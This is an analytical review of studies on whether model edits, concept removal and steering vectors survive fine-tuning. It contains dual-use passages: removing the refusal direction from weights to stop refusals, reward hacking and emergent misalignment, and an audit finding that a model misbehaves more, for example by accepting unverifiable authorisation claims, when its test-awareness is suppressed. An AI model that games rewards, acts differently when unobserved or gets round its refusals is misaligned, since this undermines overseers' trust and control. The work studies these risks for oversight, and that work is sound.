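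Cheng and colleagues report average losses of 28.71% for LoRA and 29.88% for DoRA, but the table behind these averages swaps the two labels. Recalculating the averages from the success scores, which also corrects two wrong entries for LoRA, gives 30.5% for LoRA and 28.7% for DoRA. Even this ranking is doubtful, because in two settings the DoRA score matches the score before fine-tuning to two decimal places, which may be another copying error. Without those settings, the averages are 30.1% for LoRA and 31.6% for DoRA, so the data don't show which of the two removes more edits.

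### Counting flips

The Edit Flip Ratio is the share of working edits that fail after fine-tuning, so it equals 100% minus retention. An average success score can understate these losses because emergent edits, which start to work only after fine-tuning, can offset them.

The number of working edits always falls by the number that flipped minus the number that emerged. Several published ratios are inconsistent with this. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J with CounterFact facts, success was 100% before LoRA and 99% after it. Every edit already worked, so none could have emerged and 1% must have flipped, but the reported Edit Flip Ratio is 8.12%. With 10,000 AlphaEdit edits from zsRE, GPT-J's score fell by 66 points after DoRA, but the reported ratio is zero.

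The two measures must therefore use different tests of success. The zsRE scores seem to give partial credit, because 100 edits produced a score of 99.07%, which would be impossible if each edit were scored as either a success or a failure. The Edit Flip Ratio is a sensible measure, but its published values are unsafe to use until the researchers clarify which test they used.

### Stable, erased and emergent edits

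Cheng and colleagues also read individual answers. Besides emergent edits, they identify "stable" edits, which survived fine-tuning, and "erased" edits, which fine-tuning removed. The table shows some of their examples.

| Outcome | Subject of the question | Original answer | Answer the editor wanted | After editing | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Religion of Edwin of Northumbria | Christianity | Islam | Islam | Islam |
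| Erased | Place where Laurent Cars worked | Paris | Philadelphia | Philadelphia | London |
| Erased | Origin of the series *Savdhaan India* | India | Poland | Poland | India |
| Erased | Family of the lichens Ramalinaceae | Lamiales | Lecanorales | Lecanorales | Ramalinaceae |
| Emergent | Native language of Symeon of Polotsk | Russian | French | Russian | French |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that emergent edits occur because edits made in the same batch can conflict. An edit that changes one person's language to Russian may also lower the probability of French for someone else, and so block an edit that changes that person's language to French. If fine-tuning weakens the Russian edit, the French edit can start to work. This explanation is plausible but untested. One test would be to make each emergent edit alone and see whether it works straight away.

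They also suggest that edits to common words last longer than edits to rare ones. Fine-tuning did erase the rare word "Lecanorales", but it also erased "Poland" and "Philadelphia", which are not rare. An edit changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English appears among both the stable and the emergent examples, so the same word can have different outcomes in different runs. A proper test would compare survival rates for many common and rare answers, using the same model and fine-tuning.

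### Edited facts and pretrained facts

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget what it learned in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. The loss of an edited fact therefore shows that edits are especially fragile only if ordinary facts survive better. To test this, Wen and Zhang compared 50 edited facts with 100 pretrained facts, choosing only ones for which the original model's confidence was high, with the right answer's probability at least 0.1 above the next candidate's.

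The researchers edited GPT-2 XL with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of a single layer, and MALMEN, which trains a second network to calculate the weight changes. They then fine-tuned each edited model on web text, short factual statements, film reviews to classify, or instructions with answers, and stopped when it reached a set standard on the new task. They had removed any training text that shared a content word with the test facts.

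About 80% of the pretrained facts survived all four kinds of fine-tuning, whichever editing method had been used beforehand. Edited facts generally survived less often, and their survival depended heavily on the editing method and the fine-tuning task. Wen and Zhang repeated the instruction training with Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with the following results.

| Editing method | Edited facts kept | Pretrained facts kept |
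|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Fine-tuning removed more of MALMEN's edited facts than of the pretrained facts, although similar shares of both remained at the end. Every edit worked before fine-tuning, and 81.5% still worked afterward. Editing had already reduced the pretrained facts to about 80%, and fine-tuning removed hardly any more. Fine-tuning without any earlier edit also left about 80% of the pretrained facts, so perhaps a fifth of them were so fragile that almost any change to the model would remove them.

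In one example, Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, then trained it on web text. The table shows the probability of three answers. A dash means the answer wasn't among the model's top three.

| Stage | Microsoft | Apple | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.258 | – | – |
| After the edit | – | 0.992 | – |
| 0.4 of a pass through the text | – | 0.297 | 0.179 |
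| 0.8 of a pass | – | 0.126 | 0.183 |
| 2 passes | – | – | 0.247 |

Four-tenths of a pass through 60,000 texts, in batches of 256, is only about 94 steps. Microsoft, the true answer, never returned to the top three, and Wen and Zhang found the same pattern across their 50 edits. The model usually moved to a related answer rather than to the original one or to nonsense. An overseer who checks only whether the old fault has come back could therefore miss that the correction has been lost.

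ROME and MEMIT kept the fewest edits on three of the four tasks. But when the fine-tuning data consisted of short factual statements, the same format as the edits, ROME kept the most. Wen and Zhang think ROME ties an edit to this format, so training on other kinds of text disrupts the edit. If they are right, a retention test should use the same kind of data as the company's planned fine-tuning.

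### Leaving the edited layers alone

If an edit sits in one layer, freezing that layer so that training can't change its weights might protect the edit. Wen and Zhang tried this with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. After editing layer 1, they froze everything up to layer 10, 20, 30 or 40 and trained the rest. The more layers they froze, the more edits survived, and when they trained only the layers after 40, edited facts survived as well as pretrained ones. In a second experiment, they edited layer 10 and trained only a window of five layers at a time. The fewest edits survived when the window was centred on layer 10.

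Cheng and colleagues reported the opposite for Llama 2 with AlphaEdit. Training only the unedited layers seemed to remove many more edits than training all layers. However, the scores they give for training all layers, 98.00% for 100 edits and 90.55% for 1,000, appear to come from another model. In their main results, these exact scores are for GPT-2 XL after DoRA, and Llama 2's are much lower. The next table shows both sets of scores.

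| Layers trained | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| All, as given in the layer comparison | 98.0% | 90.6% |
| All, Llama 2 with LoRA in the main results | 66.0% | 52.4% |
| All, Llama 2 with DoRA in the main results | 61.0% | 56.9% |
| Only the edited layers | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| Only the other layers | 72.0% | 60.3% |

With Llama 2's own figures, leaving the edited layers unchanged gives the highest success rate in both columns, as expected from Wen and Zhang's results. The contradiction probably comes from a mislabelled row, though Cheng and colleagues would have to confirm this. The layer comparison might also have used different training settings from the main experiment.

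In the corrected comparison, the two experiments still give different results for how much freezing helps. Almost all of Llama 2's edits worked before fine-tuning, so at least a quarter of them failed afterwards even though the layers that held them were frozen. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Wen and Zhang | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
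| Model | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 |
| Edits | One fact at a time, in one layer | 100 or 1,000 facts, across several layers |
| Editing method | ROME or fine-tuning | AlphaEdit |
| Layers in training | Later layers, or a window of five | All layers except the edited ones |
| Test of success | First content word of the answer is right | New answer is more probable than the old one |

Cheng and colleagues suggest instead that the losses occur because training fewer layers forces larger changes on each of them. Wen and Zhang's experiment counts against this, because their models kept more edits when fewer layers could change, even though they needed more training.

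Whether an edit survives fine-tuning may depend more on which other layers train than on whether the edited layer does. A ROME-style edit makes a layer return a new value for a particular key, which the layers before it produce. Training only later layers leaves that key unchanged, but if earlier layers also train, the key can shift, and the edit may no longer respond to it fully even though the edited weights are the same.

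ROME's formula shows how sensitive an edit can be. Suppose the stored keys use one direction 100 times as heavily as another, so that C = diag(100, 1), and the edited key is k = (1, 0.1). The strength of the edit at any other key q is (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk.

| Key after fine-tuning | Turn from the original key | Strength of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 0° | 100% |
| (1, 0) | about 6° | 50% |
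| (1, −0.1) | about 11° | 0% |

The formula relies on the rarely used direction to keep the edit from affecting other facts, so a small change in that direction has a large effect. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, and neither study measured how far the keys move. A direct test would be to make many edits across several layers, then train only the layers after the last edited one.

Freezing the edited layers leaves the model fewer weights with which to learn the new task, and Wen and Zhang point out that enough edits could eventually occupy every layer. With 1,000 edits, Llama 2 averaged 81.0% on the new tasks when fine-tuning could change all layers, but 72.5% when it could change only the unedited ones.

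### Small changes and unused directions

A common explanation for the loss of edits is that they make small, local changes, which fine-tuning overrides with larger ones. To test this, Cheng and colleagues compared activations in the original, edited and fine-tuned models on 80 prompts. Editing changed activations mainly from the edited layers onwards, while fine-tuning changed them much more and in every layer. Edits that survived fine-tuning had also changed activations more than edits that were erased, although this comparison used only 20 prompts of each type.

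Size alone can't fully explain the effect. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved activations almost at right angles to the changes from editing. If the two changes just added up, a movement at right angles would leave the edit's contribution intact, however large the movement was. To erase the edit, fine-tuning probably has to change how later layers use that contribution or make a competing answer more likely. The researchers also compared directions for stable and erased edits, but their description is inconsistent about which group was closer to the direction of fine-tuning.

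An edit's survival may also depend on the directions in which it changes a weight matrix. AlphaEdit uses directions that the preserved facts don't use, which ought to protect its edits from full fine-tuning on text similar to those facts. When plain gradient descent trains on an input with key q, it changes W by a multiple of gqᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. This change has no effect along directions at right angles to q. The decay formula likewise predicts that an edit survives along directions that don't affect the training loss.

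LoRA doesn't offer the same protection. Its matrix A normally starts with random numbers, so the product BA also affects directions that the fine-tuning text never uses. Early in training, while A has barely changed, the side effect on a key at right angles to q is typically about 1/√r of the effect on q, where r is the rank. At rank 16, that is a quarter. This could help explain why LoRA removed more of GPT-J's edits than full fine-tuning did, but it doesn't fit the results for Llama 2, where full fine-tuning removed more.

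### Facts learned from one sentence

Wen and Zhang suspect that pretrained facts last because they appeared in many phrasings during training, whereas an editor usually supplies only one. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested a version of this idea on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They taught the models invented facts one after another through ordinary training. For each fact, they used either the same statement repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences.

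After being taught 20 facts, the 4-billion-parameter model correctly answered 46% of questions about the earlier ones if every fact had been taught with varied examples, and 1% if every fact had been taught as a repeated statement. To find out whether the difference came from how the earlier facts were taught or how the later ones were, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more, varying the teaching method separately at each stage. The table shows how many questions about the first fact the model still answered correctly.

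| First fact taught with | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples of the first fact did not protect it. How well it survived depended on how the researchers taught the later facts. This counts against Wen and Zhang's explanation, though 24 examples are far fewer than a model sees of a well-known fact in pretraining. O'Neill and colleagues add that repeating one sentence moved the weights further overall than the same number of steps on varied examples. Training on varied examples of the later facts may therefore have done less damage because it changed the model less.

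They also tried to keep successive LoRA updates at right angles to each other. This reduced the overlap between updates from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on questions about earlier facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%, which isn't clear evidence of a benefit. The updates hardly overlapped to begin with, so the test had little room to show a benefit. The result is still discouraging for Cheng and colleagues' proposal to keep fine-tuning out of the directions that edits use.

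The model kept traces of some forgotten facts. In 54 cases it failed every question about a fact, yet the sentence stating that fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. Most of the wrong answers contained a fact learned later. This suggests that newer facts were crowding out older ones without erasing them, but O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that anyone could recover the older facts. Training on varied examples also had side effects. After the model had learned 20 facts, its average score on a small set of general tasks fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

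Old facts can also persist after a model learns new ones. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that a model updated by further fine-tuning can give the new answer when asked, but accept both the old and new answers as correct when asked to verify them. A retention test that only checks the model's direct answers would miss this.

Later edits can displace earlier ones, as fine-tuning can, but studies of AlphaEdit disagree about how. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), AlphaEdit's success after 1,000 edits was fairly high for the latest 200 and dropped sharply for the first 200. *ForgetBench* (2026) found that AlphaEdit kept earlier edits well on questions in their original wording, but much less reliably on rephrased ones.

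### Relearning a removed concept

Some edits remove something from a model instead of adding a fact. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied whether retraining reverses this kind of edit. They used small models that label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same labelling task.

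DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter model, recovered almost completely within two passes through the data. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of names it found.

| Stage | F1 |
|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 |
| After removal | 0.034 |
| After 2 passes of retraining | 0.915 |
| After 8 passes | 0.928 |

After retraining, the concept returned in a different part of DistilBERT. Neurons that responded to place names had been most common in the last layer, but now they were most common two layers earlier. The neurons that began responding to the concept had tended to respond to similar concepts before. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also responded to "Damascus" after retraining. An inspector who checked only the neurons that the editor had disabled could therefore miss the concept's return.

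The model's recovery isn't surprising, because the retraining data required it to recognise place names. This retraining is closer to resuming training on the Seaquest score than to fine-tuning on unrelated text. The removal also wasn't very precise. Zeroing half the neurons damaged DistilBERT's labelling of all names about as badly as its labelling of places. In DistilGPT2, another small model, removing neurons at random lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, while removing the place-name neurons lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385. The experiment is good evidence that networks can rebuild an ability their training rewards, but weaker evidence about edits that target a single concept.

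### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence on retention comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not*, but they studied how deeply a model takes up a new fact, not how long it keeps that fact through further training. They compared AlphaEdit, prompts, and fine-tuning on 40,000 documents that a language model wrote as if a false claim were true.

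One false claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F. After training on the documents, the model used this temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven, and usually maintained its false claims when another model argued against them. Facts inserted with AlphaEdit rarely carried over to related tasks. Facts given in a prompt did carry over, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. Training on the documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. The study didn't test whether facts that a model uses widely survive fine-tuning better, though that would be reasonable to expect.

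There seems to be no published test of whether edits such as ROME's survive reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train language models. The closest evidence concerns beliefs taught through synthetic documents. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in other ways. Jose and Stastny first trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that the models would then learn it without the wider misbehaviour. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on tasks that could be exploited.

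The documents led the models to describe reward hacking favourably, but the models still became broadly misaligned once they learned to hack. Telling models during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable prevented this misalignment. Jose and Stastny found that documents could steer later training predictably when they introduced a new association, but had unpredictable effects when used to override an existing one. Most corrections by an overseer are meant to override an existing association. Asking a model about a correction is therefore a poor substitute for testing its behaviour after the next round of training.

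## Steering a language model's activations

Steering adds a vector, stored outside the weights, to a model's activations each time the model runs. Fine-tuning doesn't change the vector, but it does change the layers the vector acts on, so the vector may have a weaker or different effect afterwards. Some researchers also steer a model during training to keep an unwanted trait out of the weights.

### Finding a direction

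The usual method compares two sets of prompts, one that brings out a behaviour and one that doesn't. The editor records the activations h at one layer for every prompt, averages each set and subtracts:

v = mean of h with the behaviour − mean of h without it

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, read the activations at the last token of the user's message and then scale v to length 1. While the model writes, the software replaces h at the chosen layer with

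h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one suppresses it. To remove the direction, the software can instead subtract the activation's component along it, which gives h′ = h − v(vᵀh).

A direction can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of reusable parts. It computes a list of numbers f from h, most of them zero, and reconstructs h as Df + b. Its training minimises

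‖h − (Df + b)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the fᵢ can't be negative and the second term penalises using many of them at once. Each activation thus becomes a sum of a few columns of D, called features. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which its number is high. To steer with it, they hold that number at a chosen value, which moves h along the feature's column. This saves writing contrasting prompts, but the label describes when a feature is active, which is weaker evidence about what happens when somebody turns it up.

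### Why a stronger push does more damage

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the first tracking brevity and the second expertise. Activations average (2, 0.5) on prompts that ask for brief answers and (0, 2) on prompts that ask for long ones. The difference is (2, −1.5), and dividing it by its length, 2.5, gives v = (0.8, −0.6). The editor wanted only brevity, but the brief answers in the sample were also less expert, so v includes both differences.

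Now suppose we steer a prompt whose activation is (0, 2), and later layers produce a brief answer if the first number is at least 1.5 and an expert answer if the second is at least 1.

| α | Steered activation | Brief? | Expert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | No | Yes |
| 1 | (0.8, 1.4) | No | Yes |
| 2 | (1.6, 0.8) | Yes | No |
| 5 | (4, −1) | Yes | No |

Brevity requires an α of at least 1.88, but expertise is lost above 1.67, so no α gives both. For a prompt that starts at (0.5, 2), any α from 1.25 to 1.67 gives both. An editor who uses the same α for every prompt will therefore get different results on different prompts.

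At α = 5, the activation is also far outside both groups of examples. Later layers may never have received anything like it in training, and their output can become incoherent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) hypothesises that steering can degrade a model through both entangled features and unfamiliar activations, and notes that both risks grow with steering strength.

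### Side effects on other behaviour

In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, amplified a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began talking about the bridge. The company then tested whether similar features could reduce social bias, in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a feature to make Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. The model also refused safe requests more often, and its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell. Refusals didn't explain the lower scores, since the model never refused a benchmark question, and steering an unrelated feature caused similar losses. The paper concluded that steering can produce the desired behaviour but may harm overall performance, and said Anthropic's evaluation had reached the same conclusion.

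*PatchBench* (2026) found the same trade-off with a refusal vector applied to every prompt. The vector produced high refusal rates on harmful requests but noticeably worsened answers to benign ones, even though the researchers had chosen its strength to limit that damage.

The broadest measurements of side effects come from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, such as explaining in depth or disclosing uncertainty, and found vectors that reliably changed 47 to 52 of them in each of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a separate language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. The side effects occurred at strengths that left the text intact.

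Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation. Safety behaviours fitted this pattern less consistently across model families.

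Editors can't reliably predict side effects in general from the cosine similarity of two vectors, though some try. This measure is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Ong and colleagues found that in Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure reduced thoroughness. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity can't correctly predict both effects in such a pair, because it has the same value whichever vector is used for steering. It explained at most 19% of the variation in effects, and a vector's similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with its effect on refusals. An editor therefore can't treat low similarity to refusal as evidence that a vector is safe.

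Ong and colleagues did better by using unsteered text to estimate how a push at one layer affects a later one. Simple classifiers at the later layer then measure the other behaviours. For the major side effects it flagged, this method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would rise or fall 68% to 78% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide what to test first, but roughly a quarter of the predictions are wrong.

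Averages also hide failures on individual inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) derived vectors from several kinds of prompts. All of them increased the target behaviour on average, but 29% to 43% of samples moved the opposite way, as did about half of the samples in the six datasets that responded worst. Steering worked better when the activation differences between contrasting examples pointed in similar directions, which an editor can check before using the vector.

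Goyal and Daumé propose testing three kinds of specificity: whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves related controls, and whether those controls still hold on unfamiliar inputs. Locality tests in knowledge editing mostly cover the first kind. The second matters more for a vector meant to stop a model refusing harmless requests, because the model should still refuse dangerous ones.

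### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues applied this method to character traits in 2025. Their persona vectors represent tendencies such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users regardless of the facts) and hallucination (making facts up). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their procedure needs only a written description of the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for responses that show the trait and for responses that don't. A language model scores how strongly each answer expresses the trait and, separately, how coherent the answer is.

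An editor can use a persona vector to monitor a model, or subtract it while the model runs. Chen and colleagues also tried preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Adding sycophancy to prevent sycophancy sounds backwards, but a simplified calculation shows why it can work. Let x be the amount of the trait that the weights produce by themselves, and suppose it starts at 1. The fine-tuning data contain the trait at level 5, and the software adds a fixed amount c. If the loss is

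½(x + c − 5)²

training moves x until x + c = 5. Removing the vector then leaves x.

| During fine-tuning | Trait in the weights afterwards |
|---|---|
| No steering | 5 |
| Add 2 | 3 |
| Add 4 | 1 |
| Add 6 | −1 |
| Subtract 4 | 9 |

With c = 4, the steered model already matches the data, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't change the weights to produce the trait. Subtracting the vector during training has the opposite effect, because the weights must produce more of the trait to offset the subtraction.

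The calculation assumes that the trait lies along a single direction. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, reran the method on Chen and colleagues' two models and a larger one, and found that it only partly prevented the traits. Fine-tuning on data that displayed a trait raised its score from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the scores with preventative steering at strength 3, the highest they tried, and how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of attacks.

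| Trait and model | Trait score at strength 3 | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

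The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was welcome but unintended. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on the hallucination data seems to have eroded refusals, and that the vector may have counteracted this. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of steering strengths, so the usual check of general knowledge would not have revealed the change.

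The safety tests also gave conflicting results. With sycophancy steering, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 59% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, up from 42%, while its score on another attack benchmark improved slightly. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Chen and Arditi recommend preventative steering over steering a finished model because it better preserves MMLU accuracy. Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from finished models. This pushed every trait below 6%, and coherence stayed above 89% except in Llama with the hallucination vector, where it fell to 40% at the highest strength. These tests used the original models, which had much less of each trait to remove, so they don't show that subtraction would work as well on a model that had already learned the trait.

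### Comparing ways to intervene during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes chosen directions instead of adding one. It projects them out of the activations on every forward pass and out of the gradients on every backward pass. In the calculation above, the loss would no longer depend on x, so x would stay at 1. Training therefore doesn't push the weights to produce more of the trait or to compensate for its absence, though the model can still learn the trait along a direction that the editor didn't delete.

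Drake and Eberstadt tested this difference between deleting and subtracting in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more broadly. They identified a persona direction associated with the broad misbehaviour and intervened on it during fine-tuning.

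| Fine-tuning and intervention | Broad misalignment without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank, direction deleted | 4.75% | 1.6% |
| Full, 32 billion parameters, direction deleted | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Full, steered away from the direction | about 24% | about 51% |

Deleting a random direction instead left misalignment at 4.4% in the low-rank case and at its usual level in the full one, so the choice of direction mattered. The low-rank model also kept the coding skill it was meant to learn. Steering away from the persona doubled the misalignment, as the calculation predicts, whereas steering by the same amount in a random direction lowered it. That result comes from only one experimental condition, but it's a good reason not to keep a suppressive vector active during fine-tuning.

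Another trial of CAFT was less successful. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false claims about baking cakes. The training shifted the models' activations, and the difference vectors revealed the subject. Deleting five of these vectors from the middle layer during fine-tuning reduced the shift modestly, but much of it remained in every model.

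*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods in nine setups, with models from five families. In each setup, the training data taught both a desired and an undesired trait. For example, one setup used dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and the aim was for the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Measuring both traits is important because a method that stopped the model from learning anything would look perfect if only the undesired trait were measured.

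Preventative steering at a fixed strength of 5 and inoculation prompting offered compromises that were among the best of the existing methods. Inoculation prompting uses a prompt to ask for the unwanted behaviour during training. CAFT did worse on average. Preventative steering worked in two of the three setups where a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait. In those setups, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, and CAFT did slightly better.

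Riché and colleagues were promoting their own method, which adds a small trained network that already has the undesired trait and removes that network after fine-tuning. This method had the best average trade-offs, but the confidence intervals were wide and the ranking of methods varied between setups. Methods that suppressed the undesired trait more strongly tended to retain less of the desired one.

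### What retraining does to a stored direction

Suppose a company stores a sycophancy vector in a file and subtracts it from the activations whenever the model runs. If the company then fine-tunes the model with the vector switched off, the vector stays the same, but the model's sycophancy direction may rotate. After a rotation by an angle θ, subtracting the old vector shifts the activations by cos θ times the vector's length along the new direction and by sin θ times its length perpendicular to it.

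| Turn | Effect along the new direction | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0% |
| 10° | 98% | 17% |
| 30° | 87% | 50% |
| 60° | 50% | 87% |

Side effects could therefore grow well before the intended effect noticeably weakens. How much harm they do depends on which other features lie in the sideways direction. A company that rechecks only sycophancy after fine-tuning might see that a vector still works and miss that it has also started to change something else.

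*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports a similar result, though it compares steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models instead of tracking how far a direction turns. Steering against social bias suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in fine-tuned models. This difference was not visible in the overall scores.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) gives the most direct test of moving vectors between versions of a model. The researchers trained the vectors on mathematics instead of deriving them from contrasting prompts, and applied them at every layer. They then swapped vectors between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of the same model, in three groups of related models. With vectors from the instruction-tuned versions, the base models got 28% to 38% of the gain they got from their own. Vectors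 from the mathematics versions gave 32% in one group and 74% in another.

The paper concludes that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions. That seems overstated, because although most swaps helped, about two thirds of the gain often disappeared. The test measured a gain in ability, so a vector that suppresses a trait might transfer better or worse. An overseer would do best to treat an old vector as a starting point and derive a new one from the same contrasting prompts. This usually takes little compute, because it requires only running the prompts through the new model.

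Some editors build a direction into the weights so that the model needs no extra software. To remove a direction d, they replace each matrix W that writes to the main stream of activations with

W′ = W − ddᵀW

The new matrix's output has no component along d. Adding a constant vector αv acts as a bias, so it can't be folded into W this way.

Glass and colleagues used this method to remove refusals from five models, and a related one to make answers shorter. They then fine-tuned all the weights in two ways. One was supervised training on 1,024 batches of general questions and answers, roughly 0.1% of which were refusals. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scored the model's own answers. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

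| Model | Original | Direction removed | After supervised training | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

On average, supervised training undid 69% of the effect and RLHF only 2%. More of the reduction in answer length survived, 73% after supervised training and all of it after RLHF. Glass and colleagues attribute this to the data, which contained refusals but little that specifically encouraged long answers. They warn against comparing the two kinds of training, because the datasets and settings differed. RLHF may also have had few refusals to reward, since it learns from the model's own answers and these models had almost stopped refusing.

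Fine-tuning left the edit almost intact, reversing at most 0.79% of the change to the weights, even in models that had gone back to refusing. Those models must have recovered the behaviour some other way, so an intact edit shows little about how a model behaves, as with edited facts in frozen layers. Glass and colleagues suspect that removing the same direction again wouldn't stop the recovered refusals, but they didn't test this.

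They recommend steering at run time where possible, because the editor can recompute the vector after fine-tuning. The editor can also switch the vector off during training, which may keep the weights from learning to work around it, as they could with a built-in edit.

Steering can also reach a new model through training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained student models on number sequences written by a steered model. Within 1,000 steps, the students' activations had shifted in a direction similar to the steering vector. The similarity was above 0.5 for every trait, or above 0.3 with full fine-tuning. Steering with random vectors also carried over to the students. The teacher itself has the edit here, unlike in Seaquest. A company that trains its next model on a steered model's output may therefore pass on the steering, probably with some of its side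 effects, and have no vector to switch off in the new model.

A model's activations can shift along a direction during a conversation, even without retraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) calculated one such direction from the difference in activations between a model's default assistant character and many other characters it can play. Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end of this axis during a conversation with a simulated user in distress. A steering strength that suits the start of a conversation may therefore not suit later replies.

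### Steering in audits and safeguards

Anthropic uses steering to find out whether its models behave well only because they recognise a test. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, describes an experiment with three vectors related to being tested or monitored. The auditors subtracted each vector at every layer, at about 1% of the size of a typical activation, which left the quality of the text almost unchanged. They ran 200 simulated scenarios, chosen to include many in which the model would mention being tested. For comparison, they steered with five meaningless vectors, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

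One vector, derived from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when observed, had a clear effect. The model less often mentioned being tested, and it misbehaved more, for example by accepting claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. In the transcripts that changed most, it often identified a problem while reasoning but went ahead anyway. The other two vectors had smaller and less consistent effects.

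The evidence about misbehaviour is weaker than the evidence about awareness, because some of the meaningless vectors changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount. Anthropic also acknowledges that the awareness vectors may affect more than awareness, and one of them seems to make the model friendlier and more conversational. Side effects are therefore a problem for auditors as well as editors, because an auditor can't be sure which change in the activations caused the change in behaviour.

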